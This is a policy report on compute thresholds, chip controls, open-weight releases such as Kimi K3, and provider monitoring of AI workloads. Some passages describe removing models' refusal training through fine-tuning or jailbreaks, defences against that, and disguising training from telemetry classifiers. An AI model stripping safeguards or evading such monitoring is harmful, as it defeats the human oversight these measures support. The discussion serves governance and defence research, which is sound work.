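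*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* suggests a stricter limit of eight H100s. The page, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, argues that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone.

An organisation above the limit would keep its chips but lose much of its freedom to use them. A university department with 24 H100s, in three eight-chip servers in one building, would have to declare them and their serial numbers within 120 days. It would probably have to move them to a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely. It would need to request approval two weeks before transferring any of them. Broken chips would count towards the limit until an inspector certified their destruction. Governments would enforce these rules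 with sales records, interviews, informers and sting operations against illegal sellers.

Owners of ordinary computers would have almost no new duties under the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Measured by memory, the limit equals 40 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards. Owners of smaller collections would only have to avoid combining them into a larger cluster or using them for banned training. The timetable for registering clusters lists "Never" for a single H100.

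### What the treaty would leave alone

The strictest proposal would still allow most of the distillation and small-scale use that worries critics of current thresholds. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter student with at most a quarter of the compute at which inspectors would become involved. Training the same student on as many tokens as MiniMax may have collected from Claude would take about twice that threshold, so it would need approval. R1's post-training took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and would be illegal. The proposed treaty could therefore stop large-scale reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training would be far below every limit.

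People could also keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop them once the weights are public. A cluster just under the hardware limit could hold DeepSeek V4 at 4 bits per parameter, but not Kimi K3. Someone with eight H100s could still run DeepSeek-R1.

The effect on small machines would be mostly indirect. If nobody could train stronger models, developers would have no stronger models to distil into smaller ones, and models for home computers would improve much more slowly. That benefit depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not seem dangerous enough to require close control of how people run them. They warned that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. A treaty signed now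 would come too late to recall GLM-5.3, which can already build sophisticated exploits.

### Why a low threshold needs a ban on research

Better algorithms would undermine the 16-chip limit within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two and a half years one H100 could do what takes 16 today, and an ordinary PC could do it one to two years after that. MIRI says more recent data suggest a faster decline.

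The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the threshold, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give a similar power to an international agency. But a threshold that kept pace with improving algorithms would eventually reach home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those at all, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

They therefore propose to stop the algorithms from improving. The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, probably including research on better distillation methods. It would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments would use interviews and employment checks to keep track of people with the relevant skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis,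 could continue.

Slowing algorithmic progress is the most burdensome part of the proposal, and the need for it follows fairly directly from the arithmetic. A government that wants a fixed compute threshold to keep marking the same level of danger has to slow algorithmic progress. Otherwise, it must either lower the threshold until it covers ordinary computers or accept that the threshold will protect people for only a few years.

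### Objections to the treaty

The hardware limit may be impossible to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000 and think the search becomes quite difficult below 100. The treaty gives owners 120 days to declare their chips, but Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need two years to find the clusters of 16 to 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. Newer methods of splitting training between many sites, examined in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), weaken any rule based on cluster size.

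Whether the limits are too cautious depends on whether the research ban works, and on whether a model like Grok 4 is anywhere near the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent. Even at the optimistic speed above, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to match the largest known training run, Grok 4's. But if research made training three times as efficient every year, then after five years the same cluster could match Grok 4's ability with about four years of training.

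Critics also worry that inspectors, chip registers and lists of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or state would concentrate power far more, and that legal safeguards could limit the abuse. Their argument depends on the claims that superintelligence is close and that nothing milder would prevent it, so it would not justify the same powers for stopping phishing.

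No government has adopted the proposal, and its authors say the political will does not exist. People who want to slow AI development still refer to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) names it as one of two lasting arrangements that governments could prepare during a temporary slowdown.

### Lower thresholds for narrow fields

A government could lower the threshold only for models that are unusually dangerous for their size. Executive Order 14110 did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, lowering their reporting threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²³. A specialised model uses all its training compute on one subject, so it can become very good at that subject with much less compute than a general model would need. Few hobbyists or ordinary businesses train models on biological sequences, so the lower threshold affected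 few people.

Even this threshold was hard to cross with modest hardware. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 93,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $185,000 at $2 an hour or occupy 16 H100s for eight months. The threshold would have covered a well-funded laboratory or start-up, but not a researcher who fine-tuned an existing biological model on a few chips. A harmful model that took no more compute to train than AlphaFold 2, the protein model, would also have fallen below it.

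A developer could avoid the definition by mixing enough ordinary text into the training data that biological sequences no longer made up most of it. The definition would also exclude a general model that learned its biology from textbooks and scientific papers. The order did not last long enough to show how well its narrow threshold worked, and California and New York did not copy that threshold.

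Field-specific thresholds work best where dangerous models need distinctive training data, as some biological models do. Models used for cyberattacks or persuasion don't need such data. A model that can find flaws in software learns from the same code as a coding assistant, so a threshold for "cyber models" would cover most coding assistants. Similarly, a model that writes disinformation learns from ordinary text.

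Scher and colleagues would instead use a project's field as grounds for an exception. Their proposed treaty sets a low general limit but allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. This protects useful research, but somebody has to decide which projects are safe. An exception for medicine could also allow the biological models that the executive order singled out.

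### Controls built into chips

If governments cannot find every small machine, they could require manufacturers to build limits into the chips. Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations:

- Thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip, each of which stops part of it from working when a licence runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but they would be physically exposed.
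- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case that checks everything going into and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- The performance counters that chips already contain. They are the cheapest option and the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed them for finding faults and the chip's own software can reach them.

Such counters suit large training runs better than small machines. Suppose a gaming card has between a tenth and a third of an H100's speed and achieves 30 per cent of its peak. It could write all the emails in the largest phishing campaign above in two to seven hours. A counter strict enough to prevent that would probably also block someone who played demanding games for a week. If the limit were 10²² FLOP, the treaty's level for monitoring, the card would take at least three years to reach it.

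A limit on memory would be more relevant, because memory determines which models a machine can run. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, one participant suggested capping the memory of enthusiasts' graphics cards and resetting the cap every year. Another objected that manufacturers would design cards to fall just below any such limit while keeping the same useful performance.

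The cap would also have to be very low. Excluding a 32-billion-parameter model would require a cap of 16 GB, which would rule out the best gaming cards of the past few years. Owners could still put two smaller cards in one computer, or run a mixture-of-experts model from ordinary memory. If the model size needed for a given ability kept falling as fast as Puri found, next year's cap would have to be about 1.6 GB, too little for a modern gaming card.

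Some supporters of chip regulation would leave consumer devices out entirely. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a different proposal, Plan A, that mainly covers specialised AI chips. It says that phones and laptops contain nothing like an H100, and that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute because of delays and limited memory. This is a good argument about training a frontier model, but it applies less well to running a small model, which needs only one card.

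Machines that people already own are a further problem because a rule for new chips would not change them, and no manufacturer can add a tamper-proof case or new circuits to a card in someone's home. Software updates could add some tracking, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline them. Governments could ask manufacturers to bundle the tracking with security updates, which might persuade many ordinary owners to install it, but not someone planning a crime.

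Replacing even data-centre chips would take years. The estimate Ansari cites for on-chip counting implies a wait of five and a half to eight years. If algorithms improved three-fold a year, training a model of today's ability would take between 1/400 and 1/6,500 of the present compute by the time the counters were in place. Old gaming cards would still work, and could run any models people had downloaded by then.

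## What can still be controlled once model weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from training away the safeguards. Governments can intervene before the release. Afterwards, they can put duties on the companies that host the model or restrict the supply of chips, but these measures help only against uses that need a hosting company or a lot of chips.

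### What publication gives away

Storing a model is much easier than running it. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes. A gigabit home connection could fetch it in about three and a half hours, and an ordinary 2-terabyte drive could hold it. Someone who cannot afford to run the model today can keep it until hardware gets cheaper. Removing the files from a website later affects only people who do not yet have a copy.

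Closed models, by contrast, can still be shut off through their developer. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the reversal showed how hard such an order is to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. Still, a single letter to Anthropic took two models offline worldwide, which no letter to Moonshot could have done to K3 once its weights were published.

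Safeguards are also at risk, because people who run their own copy of a model can leave out the separate filters that providers often apply to requests and answers. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round this by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request so that the model complies. Fine-tuning works because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves intact what it learned in pre-training, so a short run of further training can bring back the answers without teaching the model the subject again.

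### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove by repeatedly simulating malicious fine-tuning during post-training and adjusting the weights so that it fails. Outside tests have been discouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) found that modest changes to the fine-tuning recipe defeated the published defences it examined.

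Filtering the training data has worked better, at least for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to select which to drop. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

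Even so, that attack was cheap. By the 6ND rule, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 12 hours on one H100, which would cost less than $25 to rent. A well-funded attacker could do far more. Collecting the text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the chips, since the attacker has to find hundreds of millions of tokens on a subject that the developer worked to exclude.

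O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A user who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore recover part of what the filter removed. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a coding assistant needs the same training data that the filter would remove.

A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what happens then. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. The researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it as an agent on hacking-competition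 problems. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI treats as high risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology, so OpenAI released the models.

This kind of test is more informative than checking whether the published version refuses, because the developer probably has more skill and compute than most people who would misuse the model. But it only measures what one team could do with the methods available at the time, and users can later apply better methods to the same weights. Deciding whether to release a model by comparing it with the open-weight models already available is also risky, because a series of developers could each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, and these small increases would add up to a large one.

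### Kimi K3 as a test case

Kimi K3's weights are public, but few people can run the model at home. Moonshot offered it through an API from 16 July 2026. On 27 July, it released the weights for developers to download, fine-tune and deploy, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). Moonshot acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall. Those were the only two models ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, according to scaling01.

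K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. That means 104 billion parameters are in use at a time, according to Moonshot AI's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, but the hardware must still hold all 2.8 trillion. This would take 20 H100s, instead of the 18 needed if every weight were stored at 4 bits, because Moonshot stores some weights at higher precision.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips. The Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this hardware would cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver. 爱范儿 calculates that 25 Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each could barely hold the weights, and their connections would be too slow to run the model well.

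K3 is easier to run than those figures suggest. A cluster of 64 chips suits a company serving many customers, but a single user needs fewer. AMD has shown that the weights fit on one server with eight of its MI355X AI chips. Renting twenty H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $40 an hour. K3 is therefore too large to run at home, but a small company could afford to run it, as could a criminal group able to rent chips under a false name.

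A model's size is also a temporary barrier. Most people who ran "DeepSeek" on their own computers in 2025 were using smaller models distilled from R1, not R1 itself. Moonshot published no small versions of K3, but anyone with enough chips can use the weights to make some.

### Before the weights go out

Publication is the last point at which a single decision can apply to every copy of a model. Moonshot made K3 available through its API 11 days before releasing the weights, so outsiders could test the model while the company could still withhold them. Such a window helps only if somebody tests for dangerous skills and the developer is willing to act on the results. scaling01 noted that Moonshot's launch results covered 35 benchmarks, none of them on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or any other safety-relevant subject. The British and American government institutes ran cyber tests that month,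 but they had no power to delay the release.

Governments can require developers under their jurisdiction to test their models, as the EU does for systemic-risk models even when the weights are public. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the United States should still require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A stricter US rule requiring a licence to publish weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

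The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government has the most influence over their release. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same speech called for security and controllability, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. In a podcast that month, Trivium China discussed a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to large cloud companies about tighter controls on sending model weights abroad. Such controls would come too late for K3, but they could stop a successor from becoming public, which no American rule can do directly.

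### Companies that host the model

Some companies distribute the files, and others run the model for customers. Distributors have little time to act. Kimi K3 topped Hugging Face's trending list within 30 minutes of its release, according to 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). A site could still remove copies modified to stop refusing requests, which would make them harder for casual users to find.

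Distributors could also check who downloads a model. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to do this. It argues that identity checks would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The checks would also fail once a single verified user shared the files.

Companies that run the model have more control, because they can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, as the provider of a closed model can. 财联社 names Nebius, Baseten, Fireworks and Alibaba Cloud among the companies that supported K3 from release day. Moonshot's own API charges $15 per million output tokens, which 快刀青衣 estimates is roughly a third of the price of closed models of similar ability. At that price, most customers have no reason to buy or rent their own chips. This somewhat supports the view in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed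 Minds* (2026) that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse.

Use of K3 is harder to control than use of a closed model because K3 has many hosts rather than a few. A customer banned by one host can go to another, perhaps in a country with weaker rules. Customers can also rent bare chips and install the model themselves, so the compute provider may not handle their prompts. Moonshot's licence sets additional terms for commercial services above a certain size. A developer could use such terms to require monitoring, but it would have to enforce them in court, and a host that caters to criminals would probably ignore them.

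A government could also make companies liable for failing to stop misuse of the open models they host, which would give them a reason to monitor their customers. But if companies were liable merely for offering a Chinese model, the careful ones would drop it, and customers would move to hosts outside the government's reach.

### Which export controls could still work?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is useful when something scarce passes through a few companies that the government can regulate. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because copying them costs almost nothing.

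In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. Tech Policy Press says that the rule exempted open-weight models because weights cannot be contained after publication, and that the department does not currently enforce the licence requirement.

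Access to a hosted model is easier to cut off, as the June order showed. A similar order covering K3 could bind American companies that serve the model, but not Alibaba Cloud.

Chips are the most promising thing to control because they remain scarce. Restricting them can slow the training of K3's successors and limit how many copies a country or company can run, though it cannot take K3 away from anyone. Chinese companies have got round limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the United States responded with a rule requiring data centres to have a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia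 and Singapore, because buyers there might divert them. The rental requirement is unlikely to affect someone who rents a single server to run K3, because it applies only to significant amounts of compute.

China's own chips weaken these export controls. On the day of K3's release, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 and Atlas A3 products could run the model. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, and Truth on the Market favors abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Both criticisms concern national competition more than misuse. A control that does not decide which country leads may still reduce harm if causing that harm requires tens of thousands of chips.

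### Does a large supply of compute still matter?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of what happens when better chips and algorithms make compute go further. More people can afford a given level of capability (the access effect), and everyone can get better results from the same budget (the performance effect). Those with the largest budgets are the first to reach new capabilities.

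Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on training and a small one spends $1 million. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 37-fold every three years, the small company can match the leader's original model after about 3.8 years. By then the leader can train with 100 times as much effective compute as before, even on the same budget, so it is still as far ahead in effective compute as it was at the start.

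Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first. They want those developers to test for such abilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before the abilities spread. Having the best model is less of an advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. If a cheap model can already write a phishing email that fools most readers, a better model adds little to the attack, and owning one does not by itself protect the readers.

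Open weights speed up the access effect. In the example above, the small company waits almost four years because it has to train its own model. If somebody publishes a model, the company waits only for the open-weight lag, which is four to eight months by most measurements. The performance effect remains in a different form, because someone with more chips can run more copies of the same public model or run each copy for longer.

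### How many agents can different users run?

The number of agents that a user can run is

tokens per second per device × number of devices ÷ tokens per second per agent

An agent here is a model that works on a long task by itself. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, given a budget of ten million tokens, could handle cyber tasks that take a person 10.5 hours. To use that budget in the same time as the person, it would have to process about 265 tokens per second, which gives a rough estimate of what one agent needs. Counting all of those tokens as text the model writes underestimates the number of agents, because the model only reads much of that text.

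An RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model can write at most about 100 tokens per second for a single user. It can write more in total by serving several requests together, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every request. With four requests and 20,000 tokens of working memory for each, the card must read about 27.5 GB per round. At 1,800 GB per second, it completes 65 rounds per second and writes about 260 tokens in that time, enough for one agent working at a person's pace.

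For larger machines, DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, generated about 14,800 tokens per second while running V3 and R1, or 1,850 per chip. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3 and R1. If speed falls in proportion, each chip would generate about 660 tokens per second with K3.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Agents at a person's pace | Agents if each needs 100 times the tokens |
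|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 billion parameters | 260 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 64 H100s | Kimi K3 | 42,000 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 H100s | Kimi K3 | 66 million | 250,000 | 2,500 |

The owner of the large cluster can run about 250,000 times as many agents as the owner of the gaming card, and with a much better model. Both models are public, so the difference comes entirely from the hardware. scaling01 argues that in a race or war between countries, the supply of chips would likewise determine how many copies each side could run and how fast.

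### When results depend on computation at use

The last column of the table corresponds to a scenario in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. In this scenario, pre-training stops producing much better models and developers rely on inference scaling instead. Estimates cited in the report suggest that increasing inference compute tenfold improves results about as much as increasing pre-training compute three to ten times. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

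If each task needed 100 times the compute, a given number of chips could handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Stealing or downloading the weights would then be worth less, because the thief or user would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of using the model widely. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous.

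Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few very good answers. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon can use a lot of compute on one problem, because they don't have to serve millions of users. Inference scaling would then make more models capable of causing harm, because a weaker model could reach the necessary level by running for longer.

The exception is large in practice. A job that takes 100 times the ten-million-token budget needs a billion tokens. The gaming card would take about 45 days to generate them, while 64 rented H100s would take less than seven hours and cost about $850. More compute also allows more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the British institute's simulated network attack once in ten tries. If tries are independent and succeed at that rate, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At 100 million tokens per try, the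 22 tries would cost about $1,900 on the rented chips. A real network would have defenders who might notice the earlier failures, so the calculation applies better to work that an attacker can do in private, such as searching a program for flaws.

Extra inference helps with some problems much more than others. Ord expects the largest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and some mathematics. A computer can test whether an exploit works, so a model can keep trying until it finds one that does. Checking a laboratory protocol requires an experiment, so a model that reasons for longer may only produce a more detailed protocol that is still wrong. The exception may therefore be more serious for cyberattacks than for biology, even though Ord uses weapons as the example.

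Since Ord wrote, developers have not relied on inference alone. K3, an open-weight model, has about one and a half times as many parameters as scaling01 gives for the original GPT-4. New weights still bring new abilities, so publishing them matters more than it would in Ord's scenario.

Developers can also train the benefits of extra inference back into the weights. They let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for the board game Go, which learned by imitating its own play after long searches through possible moves. The finished system had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human player, and 3,055 without it, the level of a professional. If this worked as well for language models, users could get good answers from published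 weights without much compute. Ord considers it unclear whether it will, and notes that no laboratory was known to have done it for a language model.

### Consequences for oversight

Inference scaling makes compute more important to results, but not necessarily easier to oversee. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while a company can spread inference over many data centres. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective at controlling who can use AI. Export controls may weaken less than the other two, since they limit the total number of chips in a country wherever they are located, but they still do little to stop one customer who needs 64 chips.

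Inference scaling also makes the training thresholds less reliable, as Pistillo and Villalobos warned. Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. It would also miss an open-weight model that someone else later trained to reason at length. Ord also suggests testing what models can do with large inference budgets. This suits open-weight models better, provided that the tests happen before the weights are published and use budgets that attackers could afford.

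Inference scaling inside a laboratory is a separate problem, because a developer that uses its best models mainly to train other models could make rapid progress without the public knowing. Ord wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. Such disclosure would give defenders earlier warning of abilities that might appear in open-weight models some months later.

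### Harms that need scale and harms that need one answer

Restricting the supply of chips works best against harms that require running many copies of a model at once. Suppose a government wanted a 32-billion-parameter model to read 10,000 tokens a day of the private messages of each of 50 million people. By the 2N rule, this would take 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, or about 1,200 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. Attacking 10,000 company networks at once, with one K3 agent per network working at a person's pace, would take about 4,000 H100s. Both are far beyond a hobbyist's means, and a cloud company would probably notice a new customer asking for that many chips, but a government that owned its chips would not face this check.

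Phishing and disinformation reach many people, but by Puri's estimates they need so little compute that a chip shortage would not hold them back. It is better to intervene when the messages are sent, because email companies and social networks can see the volume of messages even when nobody can monitor the model.

Some harms need only one good answer from a model, such as a working exploit or the missing step in making a pathogen. Limiting the supply of chips gives almost no protection against these harms once a capable model is public. Defenders still have the months between when a closed model first shows the skill and when an open-weight model matches it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) therefore calls for society to prepare, alongside technical safeguards and new standards. For example, if Firefox users had received security fixes faster, attackers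 would have had less time to use the exploits that GLM-5.3 built from those fixes, however many chips they had.

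## What can providers see of a large inference user?

Anyone who needs a lot of inference but does not own enough chips has to rent them from a compute provider or buy outputs from a model provider. Both kinds of provider keep records, mostly for billing and maintenance, but they record different things.

| | Compute provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | The same |
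| Volume | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Number of requests and tokens |
| Pattern of use | Power draw, network traffic, sometimes how busy each chip is | Time and length of each request |
| Model in use | Normally not visible | Known |
| Prompts and answers | Normally not visible | Visible, though the provider may have agreed not to keep them |

Amazon rents out bare chips and also sells access to models through its Bedrock service, so what it can see of a customer depends on which product the customer buys.

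### What compute providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used privacy policies and interviews with six compute providers to find out what data these companies already collect. Customers can fake much of the identity data, such as names and internet addresses, but they can hardly alter the billing data, because the provider itself assigns the chips and times their use. Providers also measure power and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some measure how busy each chip's processor and memory are.

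Compute providers do not normally look at the code or data on rented machines. Their terms allow it only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from reading the customer's work. Heim and colleagues accept this limit and ask what providers can learn from other records about the type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it uses.

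### Telling training from inference

The simplest clue is what the customer orders. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is probably training a large model. Once the chips are running, a large training job keeps them busy at a fairly constant level, makes them exchange data in regular patterns, and sends little to the outside internet. A model that serves the public exchanges text with its users over the internet, and its workload rises and falls with their demand.

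Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs, but they doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers building such classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with standard software. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

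Better evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine types of Nvidia chip. It used only basic readings that the chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, which contain nothing about the text or the AI model. Its classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. The classifier also worked on types of chip missing from its training data, which matters because providers keep buying new ones.

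Training and inference should differ physically because, per token, training takes three times as many operations and so uses roughly three times as much energy. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

The classifier still makes too many mistakes for a provider to act on its results alone. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers who only run models and 100 who train them. If the classifier judged each customer on a single reading, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who train models and wrongly flag about 300 of the others, so three in four flagged customers would not be training models. Taking many readings would help if the errors were random. The provider could also set a stricter cut-off, but would then miss some training. Accuracy also fell when the researchers disguised training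 as other work in ways that were new to the classifier.

A regulator who does not trust the provider cannot rely on a chip's own readings, because whoever controls the machine's software can invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that the classifier had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when it updated the weights, which causes a short, deep dip in power. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probes and probably a continuous presence to guard them. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, also considers machines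 whose owner may be dishonest, and explores inferring how heavily a chip is working from how long its calculations and memory access take.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. Ansari warns that classification depends on their different signatures, which may converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model spends much of its time generating answers before updating its weights.

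Even a perfect classifier would show only that a large inference user is running a model and not training one. It would not show which model it is or what it is doing. For example, when DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to generate answers for training its small models, a compute provider would have seen ordinary inference.

### Counting the compute

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much compute a customer uses. The first needs only the bill:

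number of chips × peak speed × hours × assumed share of peak speed achieved

They calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak speed. That looks too high, because at the H100's usual peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 38,000 would be enough. The second method replaces the assumed share of peak speed with measurements, such as how busy the chips were, how much data they moved, or how much power they drew. Power is the roughest measure because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

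Either way, the result is an upper limit for any single job. A customer with 1,000 chips might use them all for one model, divide them among 50 projects or leave half idle. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer who trains one model in stages at several providers could stay below a limit on total use at each one.

A customer's inference compute indicates how many copies of a model it is running and how fast. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a provider could watch for unusual bursts of inference, such as those from someone using a model to search software for flaws. It concludes that such bursts may not stand out, or may not continue to.

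### A know-your-customer scheme built for training

The best-known proposal for using these records is a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme from Egan and Heim (2023), *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim would put similar duties on compute providers, but only for customers whose total compute passes a high threshold. They suggest initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

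The provider would convert the chip-hours it bills into FLOP and keep a running total for each customer. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give it time to check the customer, and it would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing. The checks would cover the company's registration, its directors, and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or otherwise controls it. The customer would also have to state in general terms what the compute was for. The provider would watch for use that did not match this stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who claimed only to be running a model. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

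The scheme suits large training customers because they are few and easy to spot. They need thousands of connected chips, which they usually have to request in advance, and they spend tens of millions of dollars, which usually means negotiating with a sales team. Egan and Heim expect customers to fall either far below the threshold or far above it. A provider can easily afford to check a customer's identity for a contract of that size.

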